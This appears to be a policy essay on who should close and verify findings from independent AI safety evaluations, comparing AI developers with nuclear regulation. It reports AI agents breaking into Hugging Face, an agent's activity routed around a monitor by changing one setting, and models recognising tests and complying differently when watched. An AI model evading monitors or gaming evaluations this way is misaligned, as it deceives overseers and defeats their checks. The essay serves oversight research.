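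Two weeks later, METR reviewed the same report's section on the danger that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

This is closer to an ordinary audit finding, because there is a stated threshold and a dispute about whether the company has crossed it. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it, and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report. There are good reasons to revise a threshold written before people had much experience of what it measures. But a nuclear plant operator can't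 revise an inconvenient requirement, because it doesn't write the standard.

### Returning to a revised report

METR has at least twice looked again at a report after Anthropic changed it. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic had sent METR the first version in February and the revised one on 3 March.

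The second case concerned Anthropic's February 2026 argument that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. After a first review, Anthropic planned changes to the report. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one in May, with an appendix on how they differed. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. In the NRC's terms, this would be a finding that stayed open after the company's response.

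These second reviews are the closest thing to a closure review that AI developers have had. The reviewers who had raised the problem re-examined it, as in the cheapest outside option that the NRC's working group considered in 2014, and published the result. But they were judging a document, and a developer can improve a document without improving its monitoring or tests.

METR also wrote its updated reviews before Anthropic published the revised reports. It expected the content of the public versions to match the planned changes, and promised to review them again if they differed in a way that affected its opinion. Regulators who accept planned repairs, as the NRC did with the cable findings at Vogtle, could make the same promise.

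### What Anthropic lets METR see and publish

The terms between Anthropic and METR changed several times in 2026. For the misalignment review, Anthropic could veto publication. For the work on automated research, which METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

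Anthropic used that right heavily. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators report that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

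Readers can see roughly how large the gap is but cannot check the reasoning. No US regulator appears to have a right to audit the evidence METR saw, whereas the NRC can audit nuclear closure reports.

Anthropic responded publicly this time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. McCandlish also said that this work was separate from Anthropic's programme of evaluators embedded in the company and had begun well before it.

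Anthropic announced the terms of that programme on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR's staff have access comparable to that of bank examiners, but Anthropic decides whether a finding is closed. An examiner who thinks a bank has not fixed a fault can keep the finding open, and the Federal Reserve can take formal action. METR's staff can publish their disagreement, which may embarrass Anthropic because it depends on its reputation for safety.

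### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will examine different things:

| Assessor | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own oversight during training, testing and use inside the company, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
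| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a wider review of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a public report and a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

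The nonprofit Transluce gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs.

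OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will test at least one. If it found that such a model deceives its testers, the public would not learn from the report about the problem, however serious, or about what OpenAI did in response.

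The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. Of the bodies in these arrangements, this committee is probably the best one to decide whether a finding is closed, because it oversees the company's management and can read everything. But Transluce does not describe it as having that role. The committee would also need its own technical staff to judge a repair, or it would have to take the word of the company or the assessor.

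Apollo Research, a British group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, can publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms come from passages of Apollo's announcement that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

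If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had fixed a monitoring fault for most teams but left one out, Apollo would need OpenAI's statement, or records showing the gap, before publishing that the fault remained. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful auditor would look for records anyway. But it matters more for repairs than for original faults, because an evaluator can often demonstrate a fault by testing the model, while the best evidence of an incomplete repair may be what staff say.

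Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. METR and Redwood had no such right in the summer pilot at OpenAI. They gave the company a 61-page report, agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose redactions. So OpenAI's terms have improved on this point.

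OpenAI's principles also call for giving developers time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give companies this kind of notice, because publishing a working attack before a patch exists helps attackers. The end of this period would be a natural time for assessors to check the fixes, but the principles, as Constantin reports them, don't require it.

### Complaints about the OpenAI terms

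Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

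Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for approving individual assessors and setting different terms for each organisation. Nuclear utilities also choose their reviewers, which weakens the first complaint, although the utilities have to follow published rules on qualifications and independence. The scope OpenAI sets for each assessment is a more serious limit, because an assessor who may look only at one training run can't check whether a fault there has been repaired in the next one.

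thezvi points out that the four assessments also don't test whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although OpenAI's September principles included checking whether staff had followed the conditions of a safety case. Compliance checks are the part of the work most like closing findings, because many fixes at an AI company are promises about future conduct, such as running a monitor on every internal agent.

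Even an evaluator with full access would struggle with the volume of material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating the company. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned that these had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Closure reviewers at Hope Creek were short of time with 76 findings, and reviewers at an AI company may have to judge whether a behaviour has disappeared by relying on records that no person could read in full.

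### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the developer's protections against them, and how the developer takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not require an audit, so it names no audit standard and has no procedure for remedying an evaluator's findings. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

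The California law lets companies bring in industry documents through their own frameworks. OpenAI wrote its governance framework with both that law and the EU's AI Act in view, and lists ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, among its influences. The state can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents, but that covers notifying the government, not fixing the problems reported.

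New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The state will learn about some faults from these reports after they have caused trouble, but the act doesn't create an auditor who could return to check whether the developer has corrected them.

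According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. No audit has taken place under it yet. Holding reviews doesn't by itself get findings closed, as US nuclear plants found with peer reviews. But an annual cycle gives each new auditor a chance to check the previous year's findings, if the auditor receives them and has a reason to look.

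The European Union has come closest to accepting a document that others wrote. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups. In 2025 the Commission and the member states accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Developers influenced the text but did not write it, so the EU relies on industry less than the NRC did when it accepted Appendix X.

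Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model resembles one already shown to be safe. They also agree to assess regularly whether they have followed their own framework, record where they did not, and write remediation plans if they might fall short again. The company carries out this assessment itself, and the code names no audit standard for it.

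The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk. If the developer offers commitments, Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to make them binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This is the closest provision in these laws to closure by a regulator, but the declaration comes when the developer makes a binding promise, which may be well before it carries out that promise. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is little practice to judge.

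Some pressure comes from outside these laws. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under a White House accord, and that California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court could order OpenAI to fix specific faults and prove it had done so, but litigation is a slow way to settle individual findings.

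### Rules for testing and rules for closure

Developers and evaluators have written a good deal about testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design tests that measure what they are supposed to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, describes how its members use outside assessors to test what a model can do and whether protections against misuse work. It advises choosing the timing and depth of these assessments to get the most useful results. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under.

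These documents help an evaluator produce a sound finding and help readers judge how independent the evaluator was. They do not appear to set out who may close a finding, what evidence is enough to close it, or when an outsider must repeat the test.

The nearest existing rules come from certification. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. A company can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard, as Anthropic did before announcing its certificate in January 2025. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, covers certification bodies in general and includes a procedure for closing audit findings.

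The auditors call a finding a "nonconformity". The company must analyse the cause and propose a correction. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job. In that case, the certification body must verify the correction before it grants a certificate, and if it can't do so within six months of the audit, it must repeat the main part of the audit. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the company's plan. Medicare divides hospital faults in much the same way, and there is the same temptation to rate a fault as minor.

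The auditors return at least once a year and check what the company did about earlier nonconformities. Accreditation bodies, which license the certifiers, also observe some audits, much as the NRC observes closure reviews. So AI companies already go through a process in which an outsider decides whether a finding is closed and records the evidence, sometimes while another outsider observes.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security controls for cloud services, has extended them to AI and issued guidelines for auditing model providers. One control calls for a risk-ranked corrective action plan for audit findings, with progress reports to the people concerned. An auditor can use this control to check that a company tracks its repairs. The control is much less specific than the nuclear procedure about who should judge each repair, and seems to leave that to the company.

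Both schemes deal mainly with how a company is run. A certifier might record a nonconformity because OpenAI or another developer had no process for handling evaluators' reports, and close it once staff were using one. The certifier could do both without finding out whether an agent can still hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

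## What a closure procedure for AI evaluations would need

The closest thing to a closure procedure for AI findings is a few paragraphs in a November 2026 proposal, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), on how licensed private evaluators might report on AI products. For each serious fault, the evaluator would describe the problem and the evidence that would show that the company had fixed it. The company would then correct the fault or dispute it, and document what it did. The evaluator would retest and check whether the correction had broken something related. If the two still disagreed, a panel of other evaluators would give an opinion. Unresolved faults would stay visible in the record.

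These steps resemble those in a nuclear closure review. Whether a regulator could rely on the result also depends on conditions outside the procedure. The main proposals for auditing AI do not test AI against the conditions that supported the NRC's reliance on industry procedures. The comparison that follows is therefore an inference from the nuclear case, and the cited authors may not share its conclusions.

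### A standard to close against

AI has no equivalent of the numbered requirements that nuclear reviewers use to check a repaired risk model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues made the most detailed proposal so far for auditing the companies that build the most capable models in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and they acknowledge that no generally accepted set of criteria is detailed enough. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it reviewed did not specify the auditor's role.

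In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to fill part of the gap with a rubric of good practice for each stage of building and running a system. They applied it to a tool that tags business documents and to another that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the rubric. A rubric like this can show whether an organisation works carefully, but it would not help much in deciding whether a model still assists with cyberattacks.

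Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating the criteria that evaluators can already measure reliably from those they can't, and phasing in obligations as methods improve. That separation would also suit closure. An evaluator can test whether a model refuses a certain kind of request, so the evaluator and developer can agree on a pass mark before the repair starts. The pass mark would then serve the same purpose for one finding as the numbered requirement does in a nuclear review, although two evaluators might set different marks for the same fault. Nobody knows how to set a pass mark for "the model has no hidden aims", so findings of that kind would have to stay open until the science improves, possibly for years.

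### Reviewers without a stake

The pool of qualified AI evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that it overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and the evaluators they hire. These people often know one another and have similar views about which risks matter, and many own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company but let other team members take part if they disclosed theirs, because excluding everyone who owns shares might leave too few people.

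Fees raise a similar difficulty. Other professions consider a firm's independence threatened when one client supplies more than 10 or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may not be able to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

Nuclear reviewers are scarce too, and at Hope Creek one contractor supplied most of the people on both sides. But nuclear plants can borrow analysts from one another. The nearest AI equivalent is OpenAI and Anthropic's assessments of each other's systems, but the two companies compete directly and risk more by giving each other's staff access. AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. An evaluator that loses access to one developer loses a large part of its field, whereas a nuclear contractor that annoys one utility can work for dozens of others.

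California has started to build a formal pool of organisations under SB 813, enacted in September 2026. Organisations can earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but the law does not require developers to use them.

### A regulator to fall back on

The NRC could always review a repaired risk model itself, and companies followed the closure procedure partly to avoid that.

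Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do the same for AI. They expect most governments to have trouble keeping enough specialists and matching the industry's pace, so they want private auditors under public supervision. Still, government institutes in the US and UK have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, though the institutes cannot order a developer to do anything. State attorneys general can sue a developer, but they haven't shown that they could test a model. The European Commission is the main exception because it has new powers both to evaluate models and to require changes.

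In the US, then, a developer that ignored a closure procedure would go on closing its own findings and would not face a slower official review. OpenAI's safety framework promises outside evaluation only when the company thinks it is warranted, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 25% for replication by third parties. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a similar gap in a pilot from March 2026, when a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR's public report mentions no formal route that the researcher could have used if Anthropic had refused to act.

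Several proposals would create consequences for refusing. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses, and want auditors to assume the worst when a company withholds information without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators return a result of "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by hiding records. Charnock and colleagues call for public reports at least quarterly that list the recommendations a developer has not yet addressed, with serious cases going to the board and eventually to a government body.

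These are weaker than the NRC's fallback because none of them automatically delays what the company wants. The most direct equivalent would be a rule barring a developer from releasing its next model while certain findings are open. That would need a law, and someone would have to decide which findings block a release.

### A product that keeps changing

AI products change much faster than nuclear risk models. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading AI companies. If a closure review began on the day of release and took three weeks, its result would apply to the newest model for about five more weeks.

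The software around a model changes even faster. A developer can alter the model's standing instructions, the filters that screen requests, or the tools it may use without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which each conclusion lists the conditions it rests on and lapses when one of them changes materially. But they say nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. The NRC's test for upgrades has a similar gap.

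Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on an audit, concentrate on one system, and take most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, they spend months, interview staff, and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. The third involves years of continuous access, and the fourth aims to catch deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought neither the third nor the fourth was feasible yet. When closing a finding, an evaluator could confirm at the first level that a repaired model refuses dangerous requests, but would usually need the second to know that the developer had replaced the faulty version everywhere.

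### An invented finding about a safeguard

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model refuses requests for help with a dangerous activity. The evaluator defines the relevant kinds of request, writes 400 prompts to match, and finds that the model helps with 12 of them, or 3%. The evaluator and the developer agree to close the finding once the evaluator is 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The developer then retrains the model on examples of good refusals, including refusals of those 12 prompts.

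The evaluator re-runs the original 400 prompts and gets no failures. This proves little, because the developer had the failing prompts and the model may have learned to refuse only those and similar wordings. If the retraining fixed the 12 failing prompts and a third of all the other wordings that used to cause failures, the true failure rate would have fallen only from 3% to 2%, yet the original prompts would produce no failures. With 300 fresh prompts, the evaluator would expect about six failures and would have only a 0.2% chance of seeing none.

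The evaluator writes 300 new prompts and keeps them secret. If the model refuses all of them, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 1%, and the finding meets its pass mark. But the result holds only for requests like those in the sample. If the evaluator wrote single messages in English, the result doesn't cover long conversations, other languages, or the same model working as an agent with tools.

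A failure rate below 1% can also be too high. A model that fails on 0.5% of dangerous requests has a 22% chance of passing this test and would help with about 500 of every 100,000 such requests. People who want dangerous help don't ask at random, and they can keep rewording a request. If each new wording had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who tried 200 would succeed about 63% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

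The result also depends on who or what decides whether a response counts as help. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured how often 35 models complied with harmful requests, with and without a note that a grader would assess the response. The note lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2% when another language model scored the responses, but only from 17.9% to 17.4% when a simple keyword check did. A scoring method that misses some failures would make the 1% limit too optimistic.

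The procedure would also need a rule about repeated attempts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% passes a 300-prompt test that allows no failures about 5% of the time. If the developer could make a trivial change and ask for a new test after each failed test, it would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The closure record should therefore include every failed attempt, and later attempts should use more prompts.

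### Why retraining is like an upgrade

Under the NRC's test for upgrades, a developer that has retrained models hundreds of times could call retraining maintenance because the method is familiar. But the test makes sense for a risk model because an analyst who changes a pump's failure rate can trace which results will change. Retraining an AI model adjusts the numbers that produce all of its behaviour, and nobody can list in advance what else will change.

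Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025. The share of cases in which it mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during training meant to improve its capabilities. A closure procedure for AI should therefore treat retraining by any method as an upgrade. Adjusting a separate filter that screens requests is closer to maintenance, because it doesn't change the model. The evaluator would still have to check that the filter covers all the traffic. In the March pilot, METR found that changing one setting was enough to route an agent's activity around Anthropic's monitor.

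In the invented case, treating the repair as an upgrade means testing more than the original fault. Suppose the evaluator runs these checks on the retrained model:

| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The original 400 prompts | 0 failures, down from 12 | The model refuses requests that the developer has seen |
| 300 fresh prompts of the same kinds | 0 failures | The failure rate for such requests is below about 1% |
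| 300 prompts about a different danger | 9 failures, up from 2 | The retraining may have weakened another safeguard |
| 200 harmless questions on the original subject | 31 refusals, up from 8 | The model now turns away more legitimate users |

The third result could be chance, but a rise this large would happen only about 3% of the time if the retraining had made no difference. The evaluator closes the original finding for this version of the model and opens a new one about the other danger. Unlike a nuclear closure team, an AI evaluator would need the power to write new findings, because the repair itself may have caused the new fault.

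A model that refuses everything passes the safety test easily, but customers will complain about the extra refusals, and the developer will be under pressure to loosen the safeguard after the finding closes.

Loosening it should reopen the finding, and so should several other events:

- The developer retrains or replaces the model, or changes its filters, standing instructions or tools.
- A user or researcher obtains dangerous help with the kinds of request that the sample covered. (A failure on some other kind of request is a new finding.)
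- The evaluator learns that the developer trained on the secret prompts. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting recognisable data in test sets so that evaluators can detect this.
- Evidence emerges that the model behaves differently in real use.

An evaluator can reopen a finding without starting again. Once the evaluator has a reliable way to write and score prompts, running a fresh set on each new version should take little work, and a deeper review could wait until a version fails.

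### When a model recognises the test

A model may be able to tell that the 300 secret prompts come from an evaluator. Suppose it recognises nine out of ten of them and refuses those, but helps with 2% of the dangerous requests it takes to be real. Its expected failure rate on the test would be 0.2%, and it would have about a 55% chance of passing all 300 prompts.

Models can often recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported, based on Anthropic's technical report, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 openly available models to tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people and 0.5 for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that could tell test prompts from real ones from the internal activity of each of six models.

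The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes how models behave is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing how strongly a model represented being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which remarks about being tested had a limited effect, and another that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.

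In an experiment by Nayan and colleagues, telling models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 percentage points, while telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Either message made the models more careful, so they were not simply behaving better because they expected to be graded. The effect also varied widely between models, and one model's compliance fell by 44 points. Most of the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to those. An evaluator would have to check the particular model being evaluated.

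The best check is to look at real use. If the model in the example helps with 2% of real dangerous requests, an evaluator who read 300 of those exchanges would expect to find about six failures. Only the developer has these records, and users have privacy interests in them, so the procedure would need to give the evaluator access under controlled conditions. The IAPS policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends stronger safeguards after release for a similar reason. It also recommends standard access for outside evaluators and keeping models' written reasoning readable. Until an evaluator has checked real use, the closure record should describe the 1% limit as a result under test conditions.

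### Who should close the finding

Three of the options that the NRC's working group weighed in 2014 would also be open for AI.

**The regulator.** Closure by a regulator would carry the most authority and would not depend on the developer's goodwill. It would also be slow, and a regulator that took three months to review a repair would often be judging a model the developer had already replaced. This approach suits a small number of very serious findings, especially those that involve classified information about weapons.

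The original evaluator is the quickest choice for checking a repair, and it can write fresh prompts to the same specification, so the results before and after the repair are comparable. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to accept a doubtful repair. It may also repeat its own omissions. If it forgot to test long conversations the first time, it will probably forget again.

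A second evaluator is more likely to notice what the first one missed. However, the second evaluator would probably sample different kinds of request, and a clean result from a different sample doesn't show that the original fault has gone. Using a second evaluator would also cost more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lowest level, although retesting one safeguard should cost much less.

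A sensible compromise would be to let the original evaluator close findings and have a second evaluator retest a random sample. Suppose 100 findings are closed in a year and the second evaluator retests 20 of them. If 15 of the closures were wrong, the second evaluator would have about a 97% chance of retesting at least one of them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a fund that could pay for this. All developers would contribute to it, and it would include a reserve for replication and retesting that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

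Someone also has to supervise the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Congress set up the PCAOB in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. Until then, accounting firms reviewed one another, much as nuclear analysts do. Kalkar and colleagues would have a body similar to the PCAOB check some engagements at random, along with high-stakes cases and those that draw credible complaints.

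*Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares peer review with official inspection in a mathematical model. Peer reviewers can use what they learn during a review. Official inspectors follow procedures and budgets that they fixed beforehand, and the prospect of such an inspection makes auditors work harder. In the model, inspection is better when reviewers learn little of value. AI evaluators still have weak methods for many questions, so a reviewer may not be able to tell whether their work is good. That is a reason to have inspections that nobody can cancel. However, the model treats the two systems as pure opposites, and real ones mix them.

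### Whether the industry should write it

Developers know their systems better than anyone else, and a regulator with few specialists can review a draft more easily than it can write one. NEI's procedure shows that a trade body can produce workable rules. In US accounting, the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises standards written by a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024) from the US Commerce Department's NTIA. But that board is an independent non-profit rather than a trade association, and a public authority oversees it, so the precedent supports private drafting more than drafting by the companies under audit.

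Speed is only a limited reason to rely on an industry-written procedure, because reaching agreement takes longer than drafting. Brundage and colleagues note that traditional standards take years to update while AI changes within months, and an industry group could certainly produce a first draft quickly. But NEI and the NRC took 15 months to agree after the first draft, even with experienced staff on both sides. A regulator could go faster by asking fewer questions, but its acceptance would then give less assurance that the procedure is sound.

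The most serious objection is capture, in which the industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation can look formally independent while proceeding "largely on developers' terms". They cite a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Almost every finding evaluators have published so far would fall below that threshold. Defenders of industry drafting can answer that the regulator decides what to accept, as the NRC did when it attached limitations to NEI's text. This worked because NRC staff could spot weaknesses in the text. A regulator without such staff would need help from people outside the industry, and should publish the draft for comment before accepting it.

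Another worry is that a weak early standard will stick. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits turn into box-ticking if standards are too rigid, and that companies shop around for a lenient auditor if they are too flexible. They suggest fixing general goals and letting the detailed practices change. In NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), commenters to the US government disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on the criteria. The case for starting anyway is that developers are already closing findings without written rules, so even a modest procedure would leave a record that others could check. The danger is that a regulator will rely on such a procedure too early. Acceptance could come with an expiry date, which would force both sides to review it.

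Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which banks paid to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Under the proposed common fund, an administrator would choose and pay the evaluator, which would address the financial dependence. Evaluators would still need a company's permission to examine its internal systems. Only a legal duty to give access would remove that dependence, and a trade body is unlikely to draft one.

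Evaluators could write the procedure instead, and to some extent they already do. Several people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would carry out some of the audits it recommends. Evaluators have less reason than developers to make closure easy, but they have an interest in rules that require more evaluation.

The drafting should probably be divided by type of rule. Developers and evaluators are well placed to draft the technical rules, such as how to write fresh prompts, score responses and share logs safely, because an outsider can test those rules by using them. The regulator should write the rules on which findings count as serious, which changes reopen them and who may judge a repair. Small changes in the wording of these rules can affect how many findings stay open, and companies have the strongest interest in that wording.
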